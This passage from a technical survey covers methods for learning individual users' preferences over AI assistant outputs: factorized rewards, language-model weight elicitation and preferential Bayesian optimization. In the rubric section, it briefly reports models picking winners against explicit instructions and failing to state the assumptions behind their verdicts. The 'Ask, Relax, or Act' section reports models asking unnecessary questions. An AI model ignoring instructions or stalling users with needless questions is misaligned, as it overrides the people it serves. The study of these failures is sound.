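where m is the average difference between the two responses across the base rewards and v is the variance of those differences, both computed with the user's weights. Suppose a user has equal weights on two base rewards, and the first response is ahead by 3 on one and behind by 1 on the other. Then m is 1 and v is 4. The ordinary formula gives a 73% chance of picking the first response, and VRF gives 65%.

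This makes VRF less confident when the base rewards disagree, which is reasonable for a newcomer. But v would be just as large for someone who had shown for many years that they valued both qualities equally. The width s has a similar weakness. Multiplying Gaussians gives a narrower Gaussian even if their centres are far apart, so contradictory answers alone do not make VRF less certain.

VRF's predicted probabilities are still more accurate than those of a shared model in most tests. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.084 to 0.027, though it rose slightly in one of two tests on summaries of Reddit posts. VRF computes a newcomer's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that run an optimization take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

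Gyuseok Lee and co-authors, who developed VRF, also retrained the older methods on a smaller language model. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained over a shared reward model when predicting newcomers' choices.

| Dataset | LoRe, as first published | LoRe, retrained | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users, very diverse) | +6.9 | −1.9 | +4.6 |
| Reddit summaries (real annotators) | +2.4 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
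| PRISM (real users) | +10.0 | −0.5 | +1.4 |

PReF did worse in the same tests. On PersonalLLM it predicted 94.4% of the choices of people it had trained on, but only 81.1% of newcomers' choices, against 90.5% for the shared model. PReF could not use its rule for picking questions because the newcomers came with a fixed set of nine comparisons, but a drop this large suggests that it overfitted to its training users.

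VRF's largest gain is on PersonalLLM, which defines each simulated user's values as a weighted sum of ten reward models, so the assumption behind factorization is true there. Its gains with real people are between one and two points.

### Do the personal weights add anything?

Even those small gains might not come from personal weights. A method with several base rewards could beat a shared model by modeling the average user better. One test is to give every newcomer the average weights and see whether accuracy falls, but Gyuseok Lee and co-authors do not report this test.

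Eldagla and colleagues tested this with a model that splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, a survey of preferences in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Their model's accuracy in predicting choices was about three percentage points higher than that of the existing reward model it was built on. Setting every personal deviation to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, well within the noise. The result did not change when they removed the penalty on deviations or looked only at people with 250 or more comparisons.

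The model was fitted on 140 people, and the other 60 were treated as newcomers. Each newcomer's deviation from the population average was then learned from 5, 10, 25 and 50 comparisons. The resulting weights never did better than the population average, and with five comparisons they were 1.2 points worse because the deviation mostly fitted noise. On the PRISM dataset, too, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another person picked at random.

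A result like this could mean that the method is too weak to find personal tastes. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who strongly disagreed. On one split of the data, each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set shared by all users predicted 52%. They also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong personal preferences in datasets of this size, but they acknowledge that it could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.

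Defenders of factorization can point out that PReF selects questions that bring out differences between people, while Eldagla and colleagues had to use whatever comparisons the datasets contained. They can also point to images, where personal weights do help. Bai and colleagues tested 631 real users of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images. Among those with 31 to 60 comparisons for training, personal weights predicted 77.1% of further choices, compared with at most 69.3% for a single set of weights for everybody. These users were not quite newcomers, since their choices had also helped to train the scoring model. Leaving out the population average lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

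For text, then, learning from other people is better supported than fitting weights to each newcomer. In the tests by Eldagla and colleagues, the population average worked as well for people the model had never seen as for those it was trained on, and it required no answers from the newcomers. A developer should check that a newcomer's estimated weights beat that average before relying on them.

### Unreadable directions, signs and unusual users

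Learned base rewards may not mean anything to a person. The choices determine the products λ · Δφ, but many combinations of coefficients and base rewards give the same products. For example, instead of formality and length, the system could learn "formal and long" and "formal and short" and make the same predictions. This doesn't matter if the system only ranks responses, but a labelled slider needs directions that the user can understand. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the directions can be labelled afterwards. They had GPT-4 compare the responses at the two ends of each main direction, and it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits they had used to build the data. Directions learned from real people's choices may be harder to label.

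A different approach needs no record of who made each choice. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one in each of 550,000 comparisons, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences varied most. They weighted the top 100 directions using five examples of a preference such as humour. With the smaller of their two reward models, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. But random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement came from the weighting rather than the choice of directions. The method finds how responses differ, which may not be how people disagree. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each direction meant.

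Principal component analysis leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so a user's weight on a direction may need to be negative. If one base reward measures formality, for example, a user who wants casual answers needs a negative weight on it. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, on artificial users. With one base reward, LoRe predicted their choices no better than chance, while signed weights reached 89% accuracy. With two, LoRe did as well as signed weights, because it could use one for formality and the other for its opposite. A developer can therefore keep weights non-negative by using two reward dimensions for each preference that can go either way, but this means estimating more weights.

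More answers will eventually correct a misleading first guess about an unusual user, but they cannot help if the user cares about something that none of the base rewards measures. The PReF paper suggests this as one reason some volunteers were nearly indifferent to PReF's responses, since the base rewards covered only a small set of traits. Adding base rewards would help such users, but the system would then have to estimate more coefficients for every user.

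All these methods also need a population to learn from, and PReF needs one whose members answered the same questions. PRISM's participants did not, so Shenfeld and colleagues simulated about 110,000 choices, which covered only 3% of the table. They leave collecting a large set of overlapping human answers to future work. LoRe can learn from people who answered different questions, because it computes its base rewards from the text.

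## Translating a person's description into weights

A system that reads a person's description can set a new user's weights before producing any output. It doesn't need records of many earlier users, as PReF and LoRe do, or a pool of sample outputs for people to compare, as AMPLe does.

A description can also carry far more information than a choice. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) had someone experienced in scheduling university exams write down what makes a schedule good. The description strictly ranks nine measures, starting with the number of students who have five exams in a row. Nine measures can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so it would take at least 19 questions with two possible answers to be sure of finding the right order.

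A description can also cover differences that never appear in the pairs. For example, if a household robot's sample runs all take place in bare corridors, its owner can still mention that the house is full of fragile artefacts, as in one of Hwang and colleagues' test instructions.

### From an instruction to a vector

Hwang and colleagues put the task, the objectives, six worked examples and the user's instruction into a single request to ChatGPT. Each example contains a scenario, a short rationale and a list of weights, and the model has to write its own rationale before it gives the weights.

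In one example, a child is asleep and the robot must fetch an apple without making noise. In the rationale, safety is the most important of five objectives and gets a weight of 0.6, while the four that the scenario doesn't mention get 0.1 each. In another example, the user is late for work, so time efficiency gets 0.6 and the other objectives get 0.1 each.

These numbers differ from the weights, given earlier, that the same researchers suggested for these two situations. For the hurried user, they put all the weight on time efficiency, so the robot would accept any number of collisions to save one step. With 0.6 on time and 0.1 on safety, the robot would sometimes slow down.

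The designers also influence the weights by telling the model to make them "spiked", with the top weight much higher than the lowest. That suits someone in a hurry but works against a user who asks for a balance.

Hwang and colleagues tried four versions of the request and compared the resulting weights with those human experts chose. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The plain request scored 0.530, and adding the six examples barely changed the score, to 0.529. Asking for reasoning without examples scored highest, at 0.614, and using both scored lowest, at 0.482.

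The examples may have hurt because they contradict each other. The request lists safety as the fourth objective and object exploration as the fifth, but two of the examples put the safety weight fifth, while two others put the object exploration weight there. A model that copied the first pattern would respond to a sleeping child by raising the weight on object exploration instead of safety.

Even the best score is less impressive than it looks. Equal weights on all five objectives, chosen without using the instruction, would have scored between 0.66 and 0.77 if the experts' weights resembled those in the worked examples.

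### LISTEN-U and LISTEN-T

Nothing in that procedure checks what the weights lead to. LISTEN-U, an algorithm that Jovine and colleagues presented at the IJCAI-ECAI 2026 conference, adds such a check. It chooses one item from a fixed list, such as flights, headphones or exam schedules, in these steps:

1. The language model receives the user's description and a definition of every attribute, and returns a weight for each numerical attribute.
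2. A program rescales each numerical attribute to run from 0 to 1 across the list.
3. The program computes every item's weighted sum and picks the highest.
4. The model receives the current weights and the winning item, now in real units and with its non-numerical attributes, such as the airline's name. It criticizes the choice and returns new weights.
5. The program scores the whole list again with the new weights. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the allowed number of model calls runs out, and the algorithm returns the last winner.

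Suppose a traveller writes, "Cheap, please, but I have a meeting early the next morning," and the search finds three flights. We rescale price and duration so that 1 is the best value on the list.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Cheapness | Speed | Score with weights 0.8, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.6, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stops | $180 | 9 hours | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One stop | $240 | 5 hours | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
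| Direct | $420 | 3 hours | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the model starts with weights of 0.8 on cheapness and 0.2 on speed, the two-stop flight wins. A speed score of 0 would be hard for the model to interpret, but a nine-hour journey that lands at one in the morning clearly conflicts with an early meeting. The model might therefore change the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the one-stop flight then wins.

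The traveller answers no questions after the opening description, so the loop gives the model new information only about the flights. The model can correct weights whose result clearly contradicts the description, but it can't determine whether this traveller would pay another $180 to save two hours.

LISTEN-T, the other algorithm in the same work, uses no weights. The program draws a random batch of items, and the model picks the one that best fits the description. After several batches, the model chooses among the winners. This method can respect a limit such as "no more than $400", which a weighted sum can't express. Jovine and colleagues found that LISTEN-T performed more robustly than the other algorithm across their tasks.

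But the best item may never enter LISTEN-T's tournament. With 25 model calls and batches of 32, as in the main experiments, each of the 4,938 schedules in the exam task has only about a 14% chance of entering, while LISTEN-U scores all of them. LISTEN-T also can't supply weights to an assistant that takes them as input. LILO, another system of this kind, has a language model judge outcomes and then fits a utility function to those judgments.

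### "Mostly" has no fixed value

If a user of the four-setting assistant asks for answers that are "mostly thorough", the weight w on thoroughness is presumably above one half. But setting B is best at 0.6 and setting A at 0.7, and "mostly" could mean either weight. People also have trouble interpreting other people's descriptions. When Jovine and colleagues gave the descriptions to four human readers, the readers' top choices varied widely, and many were not among the items the describer had ranked.

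One remedy is to translate the word into a range of weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, work out how to use such a range when a language model judges two responses on several criteria. For a set W of admissible weights, a program computes

lowest = min w · Δr and highest = max w · Δr, over all w in W,

where Δr is the difference between the two outcome vectors. If both numbers are positive, the first option wins for every admissible weight. If both are negative, the second does. Otherwise the description doesn't determine a winner.

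Suppose "mostly thorough" means that w lies between 0.5 and 0.9. B's advantage over C, 0.7w − 0.3, then runs from 0.05 to 0.33, so B is better than C throughout the range. A's advantage over B, 0.6w − 0.4, runs from −0.10 to 0.14, so either could be better and the system should show the user both. If the user had asked for "about equal" and we read that as 0.45 to 0.6, B would beat every other setting and asking the user to choose would waste their time.

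*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make this distinction themselves. Its tasks use incomplete rankings and objectives instead of weights, but the same rule applies. The model should act if one option is acceptable on every reading, and ask if each reading has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable on all of them. If nothing satisfies the user's requirements, the model should propose relaxing one. GPT-6 Astra got 93% of 4,320 tasks right, and 303 of its 321 failures were on tasks where it should have acted. Claude 5 Sonnet had the same weakness, with 468 of its 551 errors on such tasks.

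Both models were therefore much better at recognizing necessary questions than at leaving out unnecessary ones. Clearer instructions about the form of the answer reduced the errors considerably. With numerical weights, a designer does not need to rely on the model to judge whether a question is necessary. The model can propose a range of weights, and a program can check whether any weights in that range change the choice.

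### Importance depends on the range

Even someone who could state their weights exactly would need to know the options. Suppose the flight search also returns a $1,620 business-class ticket for a five-hour journey. Nobody in this example would buy it, because the one-stop flight takes the same time and costs $240. But it widens the price range to $180 to $1,620, so the gap between $240 and $420 shrinks from 0.75 to 0.125 on the rescaled axis. With the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the direct flight scores 0.90 and the one-stop flight 0.84, so the traveller now gets the direct flight.

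The same weights imply that an hour is worth about $27 on the original list and $160 on the new one. To keep the original trade-off, the traveller would need weights of 0.9 for price and 0.1 for time. A model can't correctly translate a remark like "price matters a bit more than time" into weights without information about which list applies.

The example prompts in Jovine and colleagues' paper define price as the "cost of the flight" and give no range. Showing the model the winning flight in real units helps a little, since it can detect an absurd price, but one flight doesn't show how much cheaper the others are. Adding the lowest and highest value of every attribute to the prompt would be an easy improvement. A designer can also include the range in the question by asking whether the traveller would rather cut the price from $420 to $180 or the travel time from nine hours to three.

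Most people can't interpret a range of scores for a reward dimension such as thoroughness. The system has to show them outputs from both ends of the scale, which loses some of the convenience of letting them describe their preferences in words.

People may also change their minds once they see what is available. *CritLens* (2026) describes a tool for making decisions from reviews. A language model proposes the initial weights, and the user can drag bars to correct them. The tool's designers observe that after users have explored the evidence, their preferences often differ from the initial weights.

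### Silence about a dimension

A weight vector needs a number for every dimension, but a person's description leaves most dimensions out. The worked examples from Hwang and colleagues show how arbitrary the missing numbers can be. In four of them, the robot's task is to get as far as possible from its starting point.

| Instruction, shortened | Time efficiency | House exploration | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
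| Get far away, however many steps it takes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Explore thoroughly and avoid obstacles | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safety first, then exploration | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Avoid taking too many steps | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An objective that the user doesn't mention gets a weight of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. The user in the first row explicitly dismisses the number of steps but still gets 0.2 on time efficiency, more than the two users who never mention it.

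Zero is a particularly risky default weight because people often don't mention what they take for granted. Someone who asks a robot to hurry doesn't add that it should avoid knocking over the lamp. Hwang and colleagues left success out of their list of objectives because they considered it a default expectation.

Equal weights are not neutral either. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models an exact list of which of two responses was better on each criterion, and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. The models still picked one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Every choice that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses favoured the response that won on more criteria. Equal weights would give the same result, even though the instructions had forbidden a majority vote.

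In a related test, models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Noticing that a rule is missing is harder. When the researchers left the trade-offs unspecified and supplied the responses as ordinary text, GPT-6.1 Sol failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 30% of 400 conflicts.

When a user doesn't mention a dimension, it is better to leave the system's belief about that dimension unchanged. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this for investment advice. It keeps 200 candidate weight vectors, each with a probability, and takes its prior from a survey of investors, adjusted to people similar to the user. When the user writes something, a language model scores how strongly the statement bears on each dimension and in which direction. GUIDE turns those scores into a likelihood and updates the candidates' probabilities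 as it would after an answer to a comparison. If an investor never mentions fees, GUIDE's estimate of their weight on fees therefore stays close to that of similar investors.

GUIDE also limits how far any statement can move the probabilities. In a simplified version for the four-setting assistant, "mostly thorough" would make every w above 0.5 three times as probable relative to the rest. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that A is best rises from 33% to 50%, B's rises from 24% to 29%, and C's falls from 43% to 21%. C remains possible because the user may have chosen the word carelessly. If the user later chooses between two answers, that choice can update the same distribution.

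If the user mentions something that no existing dimension covers, the language model flags it as a possible new one. The learned base rewards of the previous section could not detect such a gap. Tiwari and colleagues have tested GUIDE only on simulated investors, so it is not yet known how well it interprets what real people write.

### Does the same description give the same numbers?

All these methods also assume that a language model interprets a given description consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption with dollar values in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a traveller's or tenant's description and asked how much the person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. They also presented two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between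 them.

The answers to the two kinds of question should be consistent. If a person would pay at most $500 for one flight and $420 for another, they should prefer the first until it costs $80 more than the second. The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the averages to reduce the effect of random variation. Depending on the model, the averages still differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. In 2% to 13%, the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers.

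Many of these disagreements were large relative to the offers' prices. Across all the questions, the best-fitting set of dollar values missed the models' average answers by about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Weights are exchange rates between dimensions, so if a model's dollar trade-offs depend on the form of the question, its weights may well too, although Ford and colleagues did not test weight vectors. A designer can check by asking for the weights several times in different wordings, and can treat the spread as uncertainty.

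Stable answers can still be wrong, because a model may rely on its general idea of a good flight and ignore the description. Jovine and colleagues tested this by deleting the user's description from their prompts. Llama 3.3 70B generally made worse choices without it, but the deletion made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in most cases.

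## Learning a utility function over outcomes with preferential Bayesian optimization

Preferential Bayesian optimization learns how a person values whole outcome vectors and searches for the best outcome the system can produce. Unlike methods that use a language model to turn a description into weights, it doesn't assume that some set of weights fits the person, so the valuation can have any shape.

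To see what this could gain, suppose a user of the four-setting assistant wants thoroughness and brevity in a ratio of two to three, and judges an answer by whichever falls further short:

U = min(thoroughness / 0.4, brevity / 0.6).

This user values A at 0.33, B at 1.00, C at 0.75 and D at 1.20. D is their favourite, but no trade-off weights select it.

### Gaussian processes

A few answers alone can't determine a function of unknown shape, so a Gaussian process adds the mild assumption that similar outcomes usually have similar utilities.

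Formally, a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the utility of each outcome as an unknown number with a normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives the correlation between the utilities of any two outcomes. A common kernel is

k(r, r′) = exp(−‖r − r′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ‖r − r′‖ is the distance between two outcome vectors and ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 0.3, the utilities of C and D have a correlation of 0.72, so learning that a user likes C is good evidence that they like D. A and C are far apart and have a correlation of 0.01.

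Once some values of the function are known, the usual rules for normal variables give a mean and a standard deviation at every other input. The standard deviation is small near the known points and grows with distance from them. Bayesian optimization uses the mean and standard deviation to find the highest point of a function that takes a lot of time or effort to evaluate. An acquisition function scores every input the system could try next. A popular choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new input would improve on the best one so far.

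Nobody can measure a person's utility directly, so the data have to be comparisons. The standard way to use them comes from a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani. They put a Gaussian process prior on the utility function and modelled each choice as

P(user picks X over Y) = Φ((U(X) − U(Y)) / √2λ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ is the choice noise. This amounts to adding an independent normal error with standard deviation λ to the user's valuation of each option. The curve is S-shaped, much like the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. After such an answer the distribution over functions is no longer exactly Gaussian, so they replaced it with a Gaussian that matches its peak and its curvature there, which is known as the Laplace approximation.

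Preferential Bayesian optimization searches for a person's favourite design by showing them designs to compare. Javier González and co-authors formalized it in 2017.

### Separate models for outcomes and for taste

Showing people designs works badly when each design takes a long experiment to evaluate, because they have to wait for results before answering the next question. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case. Its typical user is an engineer tuning a website with live tests that each report several metrics. People often can't write down a formula that combines the metrics, and mapping the whole front would include parts the engineer doesn't care about.

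Lin and colleagues split the problem in two. A function f gives the outcome vector that each setting x produces, and the utility function U gives the value of that outcome to the person. The goal is the setting with the highest U(f(x)). Neither function is known, so each gets its own Gaussian process, and the work proceeds in rounds:

1. The system runs a batch of experiments and fits the model of f to the results.
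2. The person compares pairs of outcome vectors. The system refits the model of U after every answer and chooses the next pair immediately.
3. The system chooses the next batch of experiments by expected improvement in utility, averaged over the uncertainty in both models.
4. After the last round, the person sees the results of all the experiments and picks one.

In step 2, the person can compare pairs of outcomes that no experiment has produced yet, because the model of f predicts which outcomes are attainable. The utility function can also peak in the middle of a scale. Lin and colleagues mention a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, and no weight on stiffness can express that preference.

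### Choosing the next comparison

Suppose for now that the set of attainable outcomes is known. If the questions stopped here, the system should hand over the outcome with the highest expected utility. One more question is therefore worth the expected rise in that maximum:

V(X, Y) = E[max E(U(r) | the new answer)] − max E(U(r)),

where both maxima run over all attainable outcomes r. Computing V is slow, because for every candidate pair the system has to imagine each answer, update the model and search all the outcomes again.

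Lin and colleagues prove that a much simpler score leads to an equally good question. They call it the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO(X, Y) = E[max{U(X), U(Y)}].

The proof assumes that the user makes no errors. Let W(X, Y), the first term of V, be the expected utility of what the system recommends after the user answers. W is at least as large as EUBO for the same pair, because the system could recommend the option the user picked.

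Now take any pair (X, Y), and let X\* and Y\* be the system's recommendations if the user picks X and Y, respectively. The better of X\* and Y\* is at least as good as whichever one the system recommends, so EUBO(X\*, Y\*) is at least W(X, Y). No pair's W can therefore exceed the highest EUBO, and the pair with the highest EUBO has a W equal to it. The second term of V is the same for every pair, so this pair also maximizes V.

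When the user's answers are noisy, the question may no longer be the best one, but its value is still at most about 0.43λ below that of the best question asked of a user who never errs.

If the two utilities have means μ_X and μ_Y, and their difference has mean Δ = μ_X − μ_Y and standard deviation σ, then

EUBO(X, Y) = μ_Y + ΔΦ(Δ/σ) + σφ(Δ/σ),

where φ is the normal density. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so EUBO also equals

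(μ_X + μ_Y) / 2 + E|U(X) − U(Y)| / 2.

The first part favours options that are probably good, and the second favours options that may differ a lot in value. The information-gain rule from the section on pairwise choices has nothing like the first part. It can therefore select two poor options for the user to compare, neither of which the system would recommend, if the user's choice would provide enough information about the utility function.

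In the problem Lin and colleagues address, the attainable outcomes are themselves uncertain. An exact calculation would take minutes per question. One of their two approximations draws a random function from the model of f, treats that function's outcomes as the attainable set, and finds the pair in that set with the highest EUBO. It draws a new function for each question.

### Simulated engineers and real ones

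Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated design problems, including a car's crash safety and the structure of its cabin. They paired these with several utility functions, such as weighted sums, piecewise linear functions whose slope changes at a threshold, and the distance from an ideal point. The simulated people picked the worse option 10% of the time.

With 25 comparisons in each of three rounds, the EUBO methods found better designs than searching for the whole front or modelling preferences over designs directly. Only an optimizer that knew the true utility did better. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments gave results that were not statistically different from those of the three-round schedule, so a person can answer them all in one sitting.

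Information gain performed nearly as well as EUBO when it also drew its pairs from the predicted attainable outcomes. EUBO did worse when its pairs came from a box around all the outcomes, because some questions then involved combinations that no design could produce. So restricting the questions to attainable outcomes mattered at least as much as the choice of rule.

The number of questions and the error rate came from pilots with data scientists and machine-learning engineers at Meta, who compared outcomes with four to nine metrics. They took 8 to 13 seconds per comparison on average, so 75 comparisons would take about 15 minutes. An engineer might well spend that long on a system that serves millions of people, but someone who wants a chat assistant to be a little briefer probably won't.

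### When the front already exists

Most of this method is unnecessary for an assistant with a trained control. The developer can measure the outcomes of every setting in advance, and trying a setting takes a few seconds of computation, so the developer doesn't need to model f or plan experiments. The attainable set is also known, as the derivation of EUBO assumes. With 100 settings there are 4,950 possible pairs, and a computer can score them all almost instantly. The only remaining limit is how many comparisons the user is willing to make.

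The utility model should use the scores of the two answers the user compared, rather than the outcome vectors of the settings that produced them. An outcome vector is an average over many prompts, and a setting that is brief on average sometimes produces a long answer.

We run the procedure on the four-setting assistant with the user who prefers D. For simplicity, we assume that this user makes no errors and that each answer scores exactly its setting's average. The prior gives every setting a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the length scale is 0.3. At the start, EUBO is highest for A against C, at 0.56, because their utilities are the least correlated. After the user picks C, EUBO is highest for C against D, at 0.76, and the user picks D.

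| Setting | Expected utility at the start | After "C over A" | After "D over C" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.56 | −0.62 |
| B | 0 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| D | 0 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

After the first answer, D's expected utility rises to 0.37 because D resembles C, even though the user hasn't seen D yet. After the second answer, the system correctly recommends D.

A method that assumes a weighted sum would give a different result from the same two answers. "C over A" implies that the weight w on thoroughness is below 0.54, and "D over C" implies that it is above 0.47. B is the best option for every w in that range, so the method would recommend B with certainty. But if the user then compared B and D, they would pick D, which requires w to be below 0.39 and contradicts the earlier answers.

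This flexibility is a disadvantage for other users, though. A user whose utility is a weighted sum with w = 0.5 gives the same first two answers but should get B. The Gaussian process recommends D to this user as well, and needs a third question, B against D, to correct the recommendation.

### The price of flexibility

The example also depends on the kernel. With a length scale of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the first answer raises D's expected utility to only 0.03, because C and D no longer count as similar. Lin and colleagues estimate a separate length scale for each dimension from the same answers they use to fit the utility model, so these estimates are rough after only a few answers.

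The number of answers needed can grow quickly with the number of reward dimensions. If we divide each dimension into four intervals, so that outcomes in the same cell are reasonably similar, two dimensions give 16 cells and nine give 262,144. A weighted sum over nine dimensions has only eight free weights. Preference exploration avoids most of the cells by asking about promising and attainable outcomes, but it needs some answers to identify them. In their simulations, Lin and colleagues began with two random comparisons per dimension, so for a problem with nine metrics they asked 18 questions before EUBO chose any.

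A designer can ask the user fewer questions by requiring that more of a good quality never lowers utility. An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't impose this constraint. After the user prefers C to A in the example, it assigns an expected utility of 0.04 to a hypothetical answer that scores 0.9 on both dimensions. That is far below C's 0.56, even though the hypothetical answer is as brief as C and three times as thorough. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the designer can condition the model on having a positive slope at chosen points, which largely rules out such mistakes.

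Requiring the utility function to always reward improvement helps less on the front itself, because no setting there dominates another and any ranking of A, B, C and D is consistent with the requirement. It mostly helps with comparisons between individual answers, where one can be worse than the other in every respect. The requirement is also false for some dimensions. A person may like some humour but not a lot, and the model would then be wrong about them however many questions they answered.

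### A curved utility with few parameters

Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, discuss Gaussian processes that satisfy this requirement, and warn that such a flexible model may still need many observations. They mainly use a simpler function, the Chebyshev utility:

U(r) = min(r₁/w₁, r₂/w₂, …, rₖ/wₖ), with positive w that sum to one.

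The user who prefers D has this utility with w = (0.4, 0.6). This utility has no more parameters than a weighted sum, yet every point on the front is the best one for some w. The numbers in w describe the proportions a person wants rather than trade-off weights, so a larger w₁ means that the person wants more of the first quality relative to the others. A system that expects trade-off weights can't use these numbers directly.

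Ozaki and colleagues also introduce the improvement request, in which the person looks at one outcome and names the dimension that most needs to improve. If the person's choices follow the Chebyshev utility, that is the dimension with the smallest ratio rₗ/wₗ, because raising any other leaves U unchanged. When our user sees B, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, they ask for more brevity, so w₁ must be below 0.54. When they see C, they ask for more thoroughness, so w₁ must be above 0.25. With ten dimensions, an improvement request can supply up to 3.3 bits of information, while a pairwise comparison can supply at most one. Improvement requests also resemble the complaints people make about answers in practice, such as "too long".

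The method treats answers to both comparisons and improvement requests as noisy, keeps a posterior over w, and selects questions by information gain. In simulations with ten dimensions, the average distance between the posterior and the true w fell to around 0.1 within a few tens of rounds, each with one comparison and one improvement request. Always guessing equal values for w would give an error of about 0.2, so the method removed about half the error.

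The main risk of a simple formula is that a real user's preferences won't fit it, and these simulations couldn't test this because every simulated person had a Chebyshev utility. A real user may accept a small loss of brevity for a large gain in thoroughness, even if brevity is already the weaker quality. The Chebyshev utility doesn't allow this because it takes a strict minimum. Ozaki and colleagues mention a common variant that adds a small multiple of the weighted sum, which permits a little compensation.

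### A front of hidden objectives

So far the reward dimensions have had scores, and only the user's valuation of them was unknown, but some qualities have no score. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li et al., 2024) considers a robotic exoskeleton for walking. The patient can tell which of two gaits is more comfortable but can't rate comfort on a scale, while a technician cares about battery life. If the two have to give one joint answer to each comparison, their answers may be inconsistent.

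For each group of designs, people name the best one for each objective, and a separate Gaussian process learns each objective from those choices. The aim is to find the front of these hidden objectives, and people choose a point on it afterwards.

The algorithm, dueling scalarized Thompson sampling, picks the designs to show in three steps. It draws a random set of weights θ. It then draws one random version of the objectives from the posterior for each design it will show. For each version, it finds the design with the highest value of

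min(θ₁y₁, …, θₘyₘ) + ρ(θ₁y₁ + … + θₘyₘ),

where y₁ to yₘ are the design's values on the m objectives and ρ is a small positive number. Thompson sampling is the general name for drawing a random hypothesis and acting as if it were true. Here it makes the algorithm try designs that might be best, and the changing θ moves the search along the front. Because of the minimum, the algorithm can reach parts of the front that no weighted sum would select.

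Astudillo and colleagues compared their algorithm with five other methods on six simulated problems, with 100 queries after an initial random set. They scored each method by how much of the outcome space was dominated by the designs it had shown so far. Their algorithm came first or tied for first on five problems and second on the other. A method that used a single, inconsistent overall verdict did worse throughout, which supports asking about each objective separately. Another of the five, an established method for measurable objectives, did worse than random choice.

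The paper also proves that, for a finite set of designs, a slightly modified algorithm eventually identifies the front exactly. The modified version sometimes compares a design with a fixed reference. According to Astudillo and colleagues, nobody had previously proved that this kind of Thompson sampling converges, even for a single hidden objective. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so we can't tell from it whether a hundred queries are close to enough.

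For an assistant, this approach would suit a quality that no reward model scores, such as whether an answer sounds like the user. But each comparison requires several judgments, and the user still has to pick a point on the front at the end. The approach makes most sense for a team designing an assistant for many people.

### LILO

The methods so far in this section can't use a person's written remarks. A language model can read those remarks and propose settings by itself, but it has no reliable measure of its uncertainty. *LILO* (Language-in-the-Loop Optimization; Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, using a language model to interpret what the person writes and a Gaussian process to choose what to try next.

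The language model begins with a few general questions about the person's goals. Each round then has four steps.

1. The system tries a batch of settings and records the outcomes. The first batch is random.
2. The language model reads the outcomes and the conversation so far, and asks new questions. It may ask the person to rank two results, for example, or to explain how one could be better.
3. The language model looks at pairs of outcomes and predicts, from everything the person has written, which of the two they would prefer. In the main experiments it labels 64 pairs per round.
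4. A Gaussian process learns from these labels as if they were the person's own choices, and selects the next batch of settings by a version of expected improvement.

One remark can therefore produce many labels. If a user writes that anything over 200 words is useless, the language model can use this to label every pair in which one answer is too long. Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried asking the language model for a satisfaction score for each outcome instead of comparing pairs, but the search made less progress.

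Unlike the method of Lin and colleagues, LILO uses one Gaussian process to map settings directly to utility. The outcomes therefore don't need to be numbers, since the language model can read and compare text. But the learned utility applies only to those settings. If a developer retrains the assistant and the same setting now gives longer answers, the system has to refit its model, whereas a utility function over outcomes would still hold.

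Kobalczyk and colleagues ran LILO on ten simulated problems, with two questions per round for eight rounds. The table shows the true utility, from 0 to 1, of the best setting found so far on one standard test function, for three kinds of simulated person. "Comparisons" refers to preferential Bayesian optimization with two error-free comparisons per round.

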